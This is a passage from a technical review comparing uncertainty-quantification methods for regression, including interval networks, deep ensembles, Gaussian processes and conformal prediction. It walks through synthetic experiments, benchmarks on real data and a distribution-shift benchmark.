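The averages also do not show whether QD's intervals under normal noise were narrow because they followed the noise closely or because they concentrated their misses at the noisy ends. Coverage at x = ±2 would show which, but the published table does not include it.

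### A gap in the inputs

Pearce and colleagues tested ensembles on the curve 0.02x³ with constant normal noise of standard deviation 0.06. They drew 50 training inputs between −4 and −1 and 50 between 1 and 4, and trained ten QD networks from different random starts. The networks' bounds spread apart where there was no training data, between −1 and 1 and beyond ±4, so the combined interval widened there.

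The interval correctly widens in the gap, but Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the increase is hard to judge. The gap is also easy to predict across, because the true curve rises only from −0.02 to 0.02 between −1 and 1, less than one standard deviation of the noise. A straight line drawn across it would be nearly perfect, and an interval that had not widened at all could still have covered close to 95% of new observations there. The experiment shows that random starts make the networks disagree where data are missing, but it does not test whether they disagree enough when the curve changes unexpectedly.

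### When noise and sparsity rise together

Salem and colleagues illustrate their split-normal mixture on a sine wave with normal noise. The noise grows and the training points become scarcer farther from x = 0. The final interval allows for both, but they report no coverage or width for this example.

The design would be a weak test in any case, because both changes require wider intervals in the same places. Model uncertainty also adds little width where noise is high, so an ensemble whose members all made the same predictions could look almost as good as one that estimated its own errors correctly.

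*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) separates measurement noise from model error using two artificial time series. In the first, the training and test data share the same wave, and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to the wave's absolute height raised to the power 0.8. In the second, the last tenth of the series is held out for testing. It contains two waves absent from the training data and no measurement noise, so any error there comes from the model. The network architecture and training settings are the same for both series, so a difference between the results should reflect the source of uncertainty. The change between training and test data in the second series also breaks the conformal guarantee.

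### One hundred inputs and an oracle interval

One-dimensional problems say little about networks that must first find out which inputs matter. Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2020), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, simulated 100 inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, of which only the first five had any effect. With s for the sum of those five, the model was

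y = 2 sin(πs) + πs + ε, with ε normal, mean 0 and variance 1 + s².

The noise therefore grows along a single direction, from a standard deviation of 1.4 at s = 1 to 4.1 at s = 4. Their oracle interval has a 90% target:

2 sin(πs) + πs ± 1.645 √(1 + s²).

They generated 100,000 cases and used three quarters to train networks with one hidden layer of 200 units. Depending on the method, they used the rest for calibration or for choosing settings. They then measured coverage on 20,000 new cases, plotted it against s, and repeated the experiment ten times.

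Their own method starts with a network that outputs a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, trained with three pinball losses. One version applies a conformal correction that stretches both sides of the interval around the median by the same factor. A second version trains networks at ten nominal levels, from 90% to 99%, and chooses among them based on their coverage on held-out data.

| Method | Coverage along s |
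|---|---|
| Quantile network, uncorrected | Below target everywhere |
| Quantile network, stretched | Near target over most of the range, intervals too wide at small s |
| Quantile network, chosen by held-out coverage | Near target over most of the range, intervals too wide at small s |
| Mean-and-variance network, with or without recalibration | Good over a wide range |
| Constant-width conformal intervals | Too high at small s, too low at large s |
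| QD | Too high at small s, too low at large s |

Even with 75,000 training cases, the raw quantile network produced intervals that were too narrow. It had more than 20,000 weights, most of them attached to the 95 irrelevant inputs, so it could easily overfit. Multiplying the widths worked well because the intervals were too narrow everywhere and the network had already learned roughly how the noise varied.

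Kivaranovic and colleagues attribute the excess width at small s to a shortage of observations. The sum of five uniform numbers is rarely near its extremes. Fewer than 1% of cases have s below 1. The training set contains about 625 of these, and only about 20 cases with s below 0.5. A calibration set drawn from the same distribution also contains few such cases, so it has little influence on the correction there.

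Coverage drifts for the constant-width intervals because their width stays the same as the noise changes. A band centred on the true curve with 90% marginal coverage would cover nearly 100% of observations at s = 1 and about 73% at s = 4. A QD network can vary its widths, but its objective still explains part of the drift, since the intervals with the smallest mean width at 90% marginal coverage would have about 96% coverage at s = 1 and 83% at s = 4. Kivaranovic and colleagues describe a more basic failure, in which QD, like the constant-width method, did not capture the changing noise.

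Their training set-up may have contributed. They used a learning rate of 0.01 without decay for every method, which may not have suited QD, given the trouble Pearce and colleagues reported in training it. Kivaranovic and colleagues did choose QD's other settings on the held-out cases, and noted that the results depended heavily on those settings. They also tested only single networks, so the experiment does not show how a QD ensemble would perform. The normal noise suited the mean-and-variance networks, which did not have to learn the distribution's shape.

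### Outliers and heavier tails

Outliers cause a different problem for a normal model. Its log-likelihood falls with the square of each error, so a few extreme observations can greatly increase the predicted variance. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, which has heavier tails. The network outputs a centre μ, a scale σ and the degrees of freedom ν. A small ν gives heavy tails, and the distribution approaches the normal as ν grows.

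The slope of the new loss with respect to μ has size

(ν + 1)|y − μ| / (νσ² + (y − μ)²).

With a t-distribution, the slope of the negative log-likelihood with respect to μ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/|y − μ| for distant observations, while under the normal model it keeps growing. The difference is even larger for the scale. For an observation ten scale units from the centre, the slope with respect to ln σ is −99 under the normal model and −3.8 under a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. One outlier therefore widens the interval much less with the t-distribution.

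The synthetic test used the line 2 + 3x for x between 0 and 5, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5x. A tenth of the 1,000 training points had extra noise with three times that standard deviation. Pourkamali-Anaraki trained networks with 16 hidden units to produce intervals with 90% coverage and tested them on 100 points from the same process.

The t-distributed network and the normal one both covered 95% of the test points, with mean interval widths of 5.20 and 6.36. A pair of quantile networks reached the 90% target with narrower intervals than either. Monte Carlo dropout covered only 78% because its intervals, like those of an ensemble without a variance output, did not separately account for noise.

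Pourkamali-Anaraki does not give the ideal width, but it can be calculated from the description of the data. If the inputs are spread evenly and the test data contain outliers at the same rate as the training data, the ideal 90% interval has a mean width of about 4.9. The t-distributed network's intervals were on average about 7% wider than this, and the normal network's about 31% wider. The assumption of normality explains only part of the normal network's excess width, because a normal model with exactly the right variance would have a mean width of 5.7.

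By the same calculation, intervals with 95% coverage at every input would have to average about 6.5 in width, so a width of 5.20 is more consistent with a true coverage of 91% or 92%. With 100 test points, the reported 95% could easily have arisen by chance.

In 20 further training runs at each of three network sizes, the normal and t-distributed networks consistently exceeded 90% coverage, and dropout never reached it. The quantile networks' median coverage was adequate, but their worst runs fell below the target. With 32 hidden units, the quantile and t-distributed networks both had a median width of about 5, but the t-distributed network never covered less than 92%, which Pourkamali-Anaraki takes as a sign of greater reliability. If all the runs used the same 100 test points, though, an easy test set would have raised coverage in every run.

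The heavier tails describe the scatter of observations, including outliers, but like any single network, this one gives no warning of an unfamiliar input.

### Gaussian processes in the same experiment

Few synthetic experiments include both neural networks and a Gaussian process. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* compares a Gaussian process with conformalised quantile regression on the curve sin(4πx), with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 + 0.6x. The quantile models are boosted decision trees, and they follow the changing noise closely. Chen and colleagues tested interval networks on three synthetic datasets but did not compare them with a Gaussian process or deep ensemble. *Density Regression and Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Noise Neural Networks* (2022) includes a deep ensemble but no interval network or Gaussian process. It uses noise that varies with the input, as well as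 noise that is skewed or has several peaks. Zhan and colleagues ranked six methods, none of which was an interval network or Gaussian process.

The adaptive sampling study by Morales and Sheppard comes closest to a direct comparison. It includes an interval network, a Gaussian process with a standard kernel, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of five normalising flows, which are networks that transform a simple distribution into a more complicated one. The study uses each method to choose where to collect the next observations, then trains a separate interval network on the resulting data and scores that network. The scores therefore don't directly measure the quality of each method's own intervals.

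The interval network's rule for choosing inputs considers the observations that fall inside the interval near each candidate input. It measures the gap between each bound and the observation closest to it, then adds the two gaps. If observations nearly touch both bounds, noise accounts for the width and more data would not reduce it. A large gap suggests that the interval is wide for lack of data. The method then uses a Gaussian process to estimate how much a new observation would reduce these gaps, so the best-performing method combines an interval network with a Gaussian process.

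The experiments used three one-dimensional problems and a simulated wheat field with four inputs, where the methods chose fertiliser rates. The one-dimensional problems all had varying noise and unevenly spread starting data. Each run had 50 rounds of sampling. The table shows the area under the curve of distance from the ideal bounds, averaged over ten runs, so lower is better.

| Problem | Dropout | Gaussian process | Flow ensemble | Interval network |
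|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 5 cos(x + 2) | 112.6 | 123.9 | 113.4 | 97.3 |
| 7 sin(x) | 113.8 | 110.2 | 106.4 | 86.0 |
| 10 + 5 cos(x²/5) | 30.4 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
| Wheat field | 614.7 | 593.5 | 730.8 | 496.9 |

The interval network came first on all four problems. Morales and Sheppard report that all twelve of its advantages were statistically significant, although three of the p-values were between 0.038 and 0.044, with no correction for the twelve comparisons. The Gaussian process and the ensemble each beat the other twice.

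The scoring network used DualAQD, the same loss as the winning method. Morales and Sheppard chose a single scoring network to measure every method the same way, but data selected with the help of DualAQD intervals may suit a DualAQD network particularly well. None of these studies compares intervals from an interval network, a deep ensemble and a Gaussian process trained on the same synthetic data.

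## Benchmarks on real data with random splits

Benchmarks on real data test methods on noise that researchers did not choose. Since the ideal interval is unknown, most of these benchmarks compare coverage and mean width. In nearly all of them, researchers shuffle a dataset, train on most cases and test on the rest, so the test inputs resemble the training inputs.

### Ten datasets and small networks

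The 2015 benchmark of Hernández-Lobato and Adams uses ten public datasets. The smallest, on yacht hulls, has 308 cases with six inputs each, and the largest, on songs, has 515,345 cases with 90 inputs each. The others cover Boston house prices (506 cases), the energy use of buildings (768), concrete strength (1,030), wine quality (1,599), a simulated robot arm (Kin8nm, 8,192), power plant output (9,568), ship propulsion (11,934) and protein structure (45,730).

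Pearce and colleagues followed its protocol in 2018, using 20 random 90/10 splits of most datasets, five of the protein data and one of the song data. Their networks had 50 hidden units, or 100 for the two largest datasets, and each ensemble had five networks.

All targets are scaled to unit variance, so interval widths are comparable across datasets. If the target is normally distributed, a 95% interval that ignores the inputs is about 3.9 wide. An interval 2.3 wide on the wine data is therefore about 40% narrower than one that ignores the inputs.

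They also tuned the training settings on a single split of each dataset and reused them in every repetition. If that split came from the full dataset, the settings were chosen using some cases that later served as test cases.

### The 2018 comparison with deep ensembles

Earlier studies using this protocol had reported likelihoods and point errors, but not coverage or width. Pearce and colleagues therefore retrained the deep ensemble, checked that it matched its published scores, and took 95% intervals from its normal distributions. The table compares the deep ensemble with QD-Ens, their ensemble of interval networks. The last column roughly corrects for unequal coverage by rescaling each width to what it would be at 95% coverage if errors were normal.

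| Dataset | Deep ensemble: coverage, width | QD-Ens: coverage, width | Reported change in width | Rough change at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 89%, 0.87 | 92%, 1.16 | not counted | +22% |
| Concrete | 92%, 1.00 | 94%, 1.09 | not counted | +1% |
| Energy | 99%, 0.50 | 97%, 0.47 | −7% | +12% |
| Kin8nm | 97%, 1.14 | 96%, 1.25 | +10% | +16% |
| Naval | 99%, 0.31 | 98%, 0.28 | −10% | 0% |
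| Power plant | 96%, 0.91 | 95%, 0.86 | −6% | −1% |
| Protein | 96%, 2.69 | 95%, 2.27 | −15% | −12% |
| Wine | 90%, 2.50 | 92%, 2.33 | −7% | −12% |
| Yacht | 98%, 0.30 | 96%, 0.17 | −43% | −36% |
| Song year | 96%, 2.91 | 96%, 2.48 | −15% | −15% |

Pearce and colleagues concluded that QD-Ens intervals were on average 11.6% narrower than the deep ensemble's across eight datasets. The average leaves out Boston and Concrete, where QD-Ens had higher coverage but wider intervals and neither method reached 95% coverage. Wine counts as an improvement even though QD-Ens covered only 92% there, because the deep ensemble had lower coverage and wider intervals.

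Without Yacht, the average reduction falls from 11.6% to about 7%. After the rough correction, the average reduction is 2% or 3% over all ten datasets, and the deep ensemble is slightly ahead if Yacht is excluded. The correction is unreliable near 99% coverage, where rounding to a whole percent matters and errors are seldom normal, but it does show that much of the reported gain came from the deep ensemble's intervals covering more of the data than required.

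The Yacht result probably has less to do with noise than with the deep ensemble's poor fit. Yacht is the only dataset on which the midpoints of the QD-Ens intervals were clearly more accurate than the deep ensemble's means, with a root mean squared error of 1.00 against 1.36. The deep ensemble was more accurate on eight of the others, and the two tied on Naval. Stirn and colleagues later found that networks trained with the ordinary likelihood loss can fit the Yacht data very badly.

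On Kin8nm the deep ensemble had narrower intervals and slightly higher coverage. Pearce and colleagues suspected that the simulated data had normal noise, which would suit the deep ensemble. They looked for a general link between non-normal errors and the advantage of QD-Ens, but the available normality tests were too unreliable to show whether one exists.

On the remaining three datasets, Protein, Wine and Song year, QD-Ens intervals were still 12% to 15% narrower after the correction. These datasets also have the widest intervals. The interval networks may have benefited from not assuming normality, or from moving misses to the noisiest inputs, as their loss encourages. Marginal coverage and mean width can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither can the other scores that Pearce and colleagues report, which are also averages over all test cases. QD-Ens had the lower QD loss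 on nine of the ten datasets, as expected for networks trained to minimise it.

### What later interval losses gained over QD

Simhayev and colleagues tested PIVEN, their loss that adds a point prediction to QD, on the same ten datasets. They first adjusted the networks' settings until they could reproduce QD's 2018 results, then used those settings for PIVEN.

| Dataset | QD: coverage, width | PIVEN: coverage, width |
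|---|---|---|
| Boston | 93%, 1.15 | 93%, 1.09 |
| Concrete | 93%, 1.08 | 93%, 1.02 |
| Energy | 97%, 0.45 | 97%, 0.42 |
| Kin8nm | 96%, 1.18 | 96%, 1.10 |
| Naval | 97%, 0.27 | 98%, 0.24 |
| Power plant | 96%, 0.86 | 96%, 0.86 |
| Protein | 95%, 2.27 | 95%, 2.26 |
| Wine | 91%, 2.24 | 91%, 2.22 |
| Yacht | 95%, 0.18 | 95%, 0.17 |
| Song year | 95%, 2.45 | 95%, 2.42 |

Coverage is nearly identical in every row, so this comparison of widths is cleaner than the one from 2018, although the coverages were not forced to match. Intervals are 4.5% narrower on average, with almost no reduction on the noisy datasets and the largest reductions on those with little noise. Both methods fell short of the required coverage on Boston, Concrete and Wine, although Simhayev and colleagues write that all methods achieved it.

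A variant of PIVEN produced its point prediction as a separate output instead of a mixture of the two bounds. Its intervals were as narrow as PIVEN's on most datasets, with the same coverage. Most of the reduction in width therefore came from learning a point prediction alongside the bounds. Tying the prediction to the bounds mainly made the prediction more accurate.

The comparison with Salem and colleagues' method is less convincing. Simhayev and colleagues replaced the method's split-normal mixture with QD's simpler way of combining networks, because the mixture was too slow for large datasets. The resulting intervals covered 97% to 100% and were far too wide. On Boston their average width was 4.98, wider than an interval that ignores the inputs would normally be. Salem and colleagues had reported a width of 1.58 on Boston with the mixture, and their intervals were narrower than PIVEN's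 on eight of the ten datasets. The two papers used different networks, so these results don't show which loss is better either.

The ranking was different on two image datasets. On 460,723 photographs of celebrities labelled with age, the deep ensemble and PIVEN both covered 95%, with widths of 2.61 and 2.87, while QD covered 92% with a width of 3.47. Simhayev and colleagues attribute the deep ensemble's narrower intervals to ages being normally distributed. But the ensemble's intervals rely on age being normally distributed for a given photograph, and the overall distribution of ages doesn't establish that. On 200 X-rays of children's hands, the deep ensemble and PIVEN both covered 93%, and PIVEN's intervals were about 4% narrower.

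Before comparing widths, Su and colleagues scaled each method's intervals by a constant factor so that they covered exactly the target share of outcomes. Their two datasets were the song data and 634,328 internet domain name sale prices, which are strongly skewed. The table gives mean widths at 90% coverage.

| Method | Domain prices (dollars) | Song year (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage around the prediction | 3,654 | 28.96 |
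| Separate mean and variance networks | 3,689 | 27.37 |
| 200 bootstrap networks plus a noise network | 3,437 | 25.74 |
| Quantile network | 3,485 | 22.46 |
| EIM | 2,756 | 21.32 |

EIM's intervals are 20% narrower than the next best method's on domain prices and 5% narrower on songs. At 70% coverage, the differences rise to 34% and 8%. Su and colleagues state that EIM's intervals were at least 1.26 times tighter than the next best at 70% coverage, but their figures for the song data give a ratio of 1.09.

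Su and colleagues suggest that lower coverage targets give EIM more freedom in choosing its ranges. Part of that freedom is that EIM can miss more often at noisy inputs, which a pair of true quantiles cannot do. One of their results fits this explanation. When they stretched the intervals of the network trained for 70% coverage until they covered 90% of domain prices, the mean width was 3,715 dollars, slightly wider than the fixed-percentage baseline. A network trained for one target may have learned relative widths that suit only that target. They did not test QD or a modern deep ensemble.

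Morales and Sheppard tested DualAQD on eight of the ten datasets with tenfold cross-validation, using larger networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. They report coverage of at least 95% on all eight, and significantly narrower intervals than those from QD-Ens, Monte Carlo dropout and Salem and colleagues' method. The one exception was Protein, where Salem and colleagues' method gave intervals about as narrow.

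Two features of the design favour DualAQD. Morales and Sheppard reported results on the same validation folds they had used to choose the final weights. They therefore chose the weights partly for reaching 95% coverage on those folds, and coverage on new data could be lower. DualAQD also averages its bounds over 100 dropout passes without adding a margin for their spread, while QD-Ens adds one. The comparison includes no ensemble of mean-and-variance networks, and its dropout baseline assumes constant noise.

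### Four classes of method, before and after calibration

The broadest comparison comes from outside this line of work. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, sorted methods into four classes and tested at least one from each:

- Bayesian methods: an exact Gaussian process and a faster variational approximation.
- Ensembles: a deep ensemble of five networks, and Monte Carlo dropout with and without a variance output.
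- Direct interval estimation: a network trained with pinball loss.
- Conformal prediction: constant-width intervals around a neural network or a random forest.

The paper describes the QD loss but does not test it, so the quantile network is the only interval network tested. The neural networks had one hidden layer of 64 units. The target coverage was 90%, and each result is an average over 50 random splits with a fifth of the data held out. Three of the ten datasets are also in the older benchmark: concrete, naval and turbine (the power plant data).

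Dewolf and colleagues ran the methods once with all the training data and once with half of it reserved for conformal calibration. Each cell below gives coverage and width before and after calibration.

| Dataset | Quantile network | Deep ensemble | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 91%, 1.21 → 90%, 1.32 | 93%, 1.19 → 89%, 1.32 | 89%, 1.01 → 90%, 1.23 |
| Naval | 100%, 0.54 → 90%, 0.37 | 99%, 1.92 → 90%, 1.51 | 78%, 0.22 → 86%, 0.29 |
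| Turbine | 92%, 0.78 → 90%, 0.73 | 94%, 0.82 → 90%, 0.73 | 92%, 0.76 → 90%, 0.74 |
| Robot arm (puma32H) | 91%, 0.86 → 90%, 1.08 | 95%, 1.03 → 90%, 1.62 | 89%, 3.06 → 90%, 3.05 |
| Residential buildings | 95%, 0.69 → 90%, 0.86 | 96%, 0.78 → 91%, 0.84 | 93%, 0.54 → 90%, 0.68 |
| Crime | 86%, 1.57 → 90%, 1.70 | 94%, 1.85 → 91%, 1.65 | 89%, 1.97 → 90%, 2.25 |
| Traffic | 81%, 2.07 → 90%, 2.94 | 88%, 2.23 → 90%, 2.57 | 87%, 2.43 → 90%, 2.85 |
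| School achievement (star) | 84%, 2.65 → 90%, 3.10 | 90%, 2.96 → 90%, 3.03 | 90%, 2.93 → 90%, 3.01 |
| Facebook comments | 92%, 0.39 → 90%, 0.29 | 96%, extreme → 90%, extreme | too slow to run |
| Blog comments | 90%, 0.33 → 90%, 0.27 | 96%, extreme → 90%, extreme | too slow to run |

Before calibration, the quantile network's coverage ranges from 81% to almost 100%, against a target of 90%. The deep ensemble's coverage is usually above the target, and the Gaussian process's is within about three points of it on seven of its eight datasets. Calibration brings coverage close to 90% in every case except the Gaussian process on Naval. That exception is puzzling, because random splits should satisfy the exchangeability condition for the conformal guarantee.

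The Gaussian process has the narrowest calibrated intervals on concrete and residential buildings, the deep ensemble on crime and traffic, and the quantile network on the robot arm and the two comment datasets. The methods are nearly tied on turbine and school achievement.

Calibration also has a drawback, because it takes data away from training. On the robot arm data, calibration hardly changed the quantile network's coverage but made its intervals 26% wider. When Dewolf and colleagues reserved a quarter of the training data for calibration instead of half, intervals narrowed by 7% on average with no significant change in coverage. When they calibrated on the training data itself, coverage fell sharply for some models, because the models' errors on that data were too small.

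### Why results swing between datasets

Dewolf and colleagues attribute the swings mainly to broken assumptions. The clearest examples are the two comment datasets, where most posts get few comments and a handful get very many. On these, the two methods that learn a variance with a normal likelihood gave intervals about a hundred times wider than elsewhere. Discarding the largest observations greatly reduced the widths. Leaving out the predicted noise variance also reduced them greatly, but coverage then fell too low. The quantile network avoided this problem because a 90% interval can exclude outliers that make up less than 10% of the data. Dewolf and colleagues also suggest that a very wide interval may be sensible for a case about which the model has almost no information.

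A model that predicts the target poorly also needs wide intervals, even if it estimates the noise well. On the robot arm data, the Gaussian process explained only 13% of the variation, against about 93% for the networks. Its intervals covered 89% of the targets but were barely narrower than intervals that ignore the inputs. A likely cause of the poor fit is that its kernel had one length-scale for all 32 inputs, so it couldn't discount the irrelevant ones.

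The random forest's calibrated intervals have the same width at every input. They were still narrower than those of all three methods in the table on concrete, naval, turbine, the robot arm and traffic, because the forest's better predictions more than made up for ignoring any variation in noise.

For heteroscedastic data, it is more informative to compare two calibrated neural networks, one with constant-width intervals and one trained on quantiles. The quantile network's intervals were 16% narrower on crime, 36% on Facebook comments and 54% on blog comments. On the other seven datasets, the widths differed by no more than 8% in either direction. Either the noise in those seven varies little with the input, or a small network trained on half the data could not learn how it varies. Either way, those seven datasets are little help in judging which method follows changing noise best.

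### Intervals that leave out the noise

Monte Carlo dropout without a variance output did far worse than any method in the table. Its 90% intervals covered 31% of points on school achievement, 35% on turbine and 58% on concrete. With a variance output, the same kind of network covered 88%, 94% and 94%. A 2026 study of forest biomass found a similar gap between ensembles. Intervals of one standard deviation either side of the prediction should cover 68% of points if errors are normal. Those from an ensemble without a variance output covered 42%, and those from an ensemble with one covered 71%.

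Li, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Multivariable Regression for Material Property Prediction*, predicted how long metal alloys last under load at high temperature before they rupture. They used fivefold cross-validation on small datasets. They tested a Gaussian process, an ensemble of five networks without a variance output, and two versions of a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over the weights. The first version approximates that distribution with a simpler one (variational inference), and the second draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The table gives the intervals' coverage and mean width on the logarithm of rupture time.

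| Method | Stainless steel (617 cases) | Nickel alloys (153) | Titanium alloys (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 94%, 0.39 | 93%, 0.59 | 93%, 1.99 |
| Ensemble, no variance output | 87%, 0.39 | 69%, 0.41 | 79%, 1.11 |
| Bayesian network, variational | 95%, 0.69 | 88%, 0.53 | 75%, 0.90 |
| Bayesian network, MCMC | 93%, 0.30 | 93%, 0.61 | 95%, 1.77 |

On titanium, the Gaussian process's intervals have 93% coverage and the variational network's have 75%. The 75% is worse than it looks because Li and colleagues extended the variational network's intervals three standard deviations on each side, which would contain 99.7% of normal errors. At the usual 1.96 standard deviations, coverage would have been roughly 55%. On steel, the variational network has slightly higher coverage than the Gaussian process, but its intervals are 77% wider. Across the three datasets, the Gaussian process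 is steadier than the variational network, and the MCMC network does about as well as the Gaussian process.

Li and colleagues also combined coverage and width into one score, 0.75 times coverage plus 0.25 divided by mean width. Like the 2011 LUBE loss, this score favours intervals that shrink towards zero width. On titanium, the ensemble scored best, with 79% coverage.

### What a random split tests

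Datasets differ in how much of the uncertainty comes from noise and how much from the model. Simhayev and colleagues also ran the deep ensemble with a single member. Using five networks instead of one raised coverage from 76% to 87% on Boston and from 87% to 92% on Concrete. On Power plant, Protein and Song year, where data are plentiful and noise dominates, it changed coverage by at most one percentage point. A random split of a large, noisy dataset therefore tests how well a method estimates noise, but hardly tests how well it accounts for model uncertainty.

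Random splits can also make test cases too similar to the training data. Li and colleagues' 617 steel specimens come from 20 groups of material, so a random test fold usually contains specimens from groups that are also in the training data. The 94% coverage measured this way applies to further specimens of the same steels and may not hold for a new steel.

Random splits are the easiest version of the task, and they are good at exposing large failures, such as a method that covers 31% instead of 90%. Small differences between sound methods are harder to interpret, because implementation can matter more than the choice of method. On Naval, Pearce and colleagues' deep ensemble had a mean width of 0.31, while Dewolf and colleagues' had a mean width of 1.92 with similar coverage, despite a lower coverage target. This sixfold difference between two versions of the same method is far larger than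 the 10% difference between the deep ensemble and QD-Ens on Naval in 2018. The two studies prepared the data differently (one used 16 inputs and the other 14), and Dewolf and colleagues also trained their ensemble on slightly altered inputs chosen to increase its errors.

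## Where training data are thin or absent

Outside a random train-test split, a model may have to make predictions for inputs unlike any in its training data, such as a hotter day than any on record. Its interval should be wider for these inputs because the fitted function is less certain there, but training a single interval network does not ensure this. Ensembles and Gaussian processes can widen their intervals, but often by too little.

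### Why a single network has no reason to widen its intervals

The losses described earlier all compare bounds with observations at the training inputs. Two networks with the same bounds at those inputs therefore have the same loss, even if one gives intervals ten times as wide everywhere else. Away from the training data, the width depends on the architecture and the bounds learned nearby.

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, so each bound is a straight line beyond its last bend. In the running example, suppose a network has learned the ideal bounds between −2 and 2 and continues them in straight lines outside that range. At x = 3, its interval is 6.3 wide, compared with an ideal width of 7.1, and still contains about 92% of observations.

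This works only because the noise was already growing at the edge of the training data. If the training inputs had run from −2 to −1, the ideal interval would have narrowed from 3.1 to 0.8. If its bounds continued as straight lines past x = −1, they would meet at x = −0.5 and then cross, which would not affect the loss because there are no training points there. A network of tanh units, which level off for large inputs, would eventually give intervals of constant width.

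The variance output of a mean-and-variance network has the same problem. An ensemble can do better, but only if its members extrapolate differently, as they did in the earlier synthetic experiment with a gap in the inputs.

### An engineering benchmark with three levels of shift

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (October 2026), Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis tested 12 methods on seven datasets at three levels of separation between training and test data. They repeated every test with five random seeds, aimed for 95% coverage, and tuned each method on training data alone, as a user would have to.

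The first level is an ordinary random split. The second is soft shift, where the training and test data cover the same range in different proportions. On most datasets, a case has an 82% chance of being assigned to the training data if it is one standard deviation below the average of a chosen variable, such as temperature, and an 18% chance if it is one standard deviation above. The training data are therefore thin at the high end, where most of the test cases lie.

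At the third level, hard shift, the test cases come from conditions absent from the training data. The table also shows how much the typical prediction error grew compared with a random split, as a median over the 11 methods that always return an interval.

| Dataset | Training data | Hard-shift test data | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old | 3.6 times |
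| Building energy | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6 times |
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours | 1.4 times |
| Yacht resistance | Lower speeds for the hull length | Higher speeds | 70 times |
| Naval (ship propulsion) | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times |
| Turbofan engine life | One type of fault | An additional type of fault | 1.4 times |
| Air quality sensor | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2 times |

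The first five datasets require extrapolation. In the last two, the inputs mostly stay within the training range, but the relation between inputs and target changes. For example, winter weather and ageing change how the air sensor responds to carbon monoxide.

The next table gives coverage for all 12 methods, averaged over the datasets. "Worst group" is the lowest coverage among subgroups such as bands of age or speed. Widths are fractions of each target's full range.

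| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout with variance output | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
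| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Boosted trees, normal distribution | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees, quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Split conformal, boosted trees | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression, boosted trees | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
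| Weighted conformal, boosted trees | 0.95–0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 where it answers | 0.36 where it answers |

The quantile network, trained with pinball loss, is the only interval network in the benchmark. No method uses a coverage-width loss, so the benchmark does not test how QD or its successors behave under shift. The Gaussian process assumes constant noise, so the benchmark also does not test one whose noise varies with the input.

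Soft shift lowers average coverage only modestly, but coverage is lower in some groups. The deep ensemble covers 91% of test cases overall and 81% in the worst group. In the concrete, yacht and ship datasets, the groups are bands of the shifted variable, so a group's coverage can fall with its distance from most of the training data. The conformal Gaussian process's coverage is only four percentage points lower in its worst group than on average. This method multiplies the Gaussian process's standard deviation by a factor learned on held-out data, which keeps the intervals wider where data are thin.

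Under hard shift, mean coverage for the 11 methods that always return an interval ranges from 40% to 75%. It averages 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two. The Gaussian process's advantage also depends on the type of shift. On the air quality data, the two Gaussian process methods have the lowest coverage, at 71% to 72%.

Higher coverage did not make the intervals better overall. Lawal and colleagues ranked the 11 methods by interval score on each dataset and found no detectable difference at any level of shift (p = 0.23 for random splits, 0.24 for soft shift and 0.63 for hard shift). With only seven datasets, the test had little power, so real differences may exist. But under hard shift, no method scored best on more than two datasets. The quantile network scored best on power plant output, the deep ensemble on building energy, and the conformal Gaussian process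 on the yacht data, although it covered only 32% of test cases there.

### What determines the width beyond the data

A Gaussian process widens its intervals away from the data, but the kernel determines by how much, as the two-point example showed. On the Naval data, a Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel covered every hard-shift test case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the target's whole range. A fixed interval from the smallest target value to the largest would have had the same coverage at half the width.

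Tuning on the training data replaced this kernel with one from the Matérn family, which describes rougher functions. Coverage on Naval fell to 80%, with intervals 1.39 times as wide as the target's range. On building energy, the same kind of change raised coverage from 8% to 48%. The conformal version's coverage fell from 100% to 54% on Naval and rose from 25% to 72% on building energy. No one could have told from the training data which kernel would do better on either dataset.

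This problem also affected methods other than kernels. Across all the tuned methods, an improvement on held-out training data predicted an improvement on random test splits (correlation 0.33) and under soft shift (0.40), but not under hard shift (0.04).

Deep ensembles fail differently. Their intervals are usually wider where their errors are larger, but still too narrow. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between interval width and error across the datasets was 0.65, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together, but coverage was only 60%. The average half-width was about 0.21 of the target's range, far below the roughly 0.7 that a root mean squared error of 0.36 would require if errors were normal.

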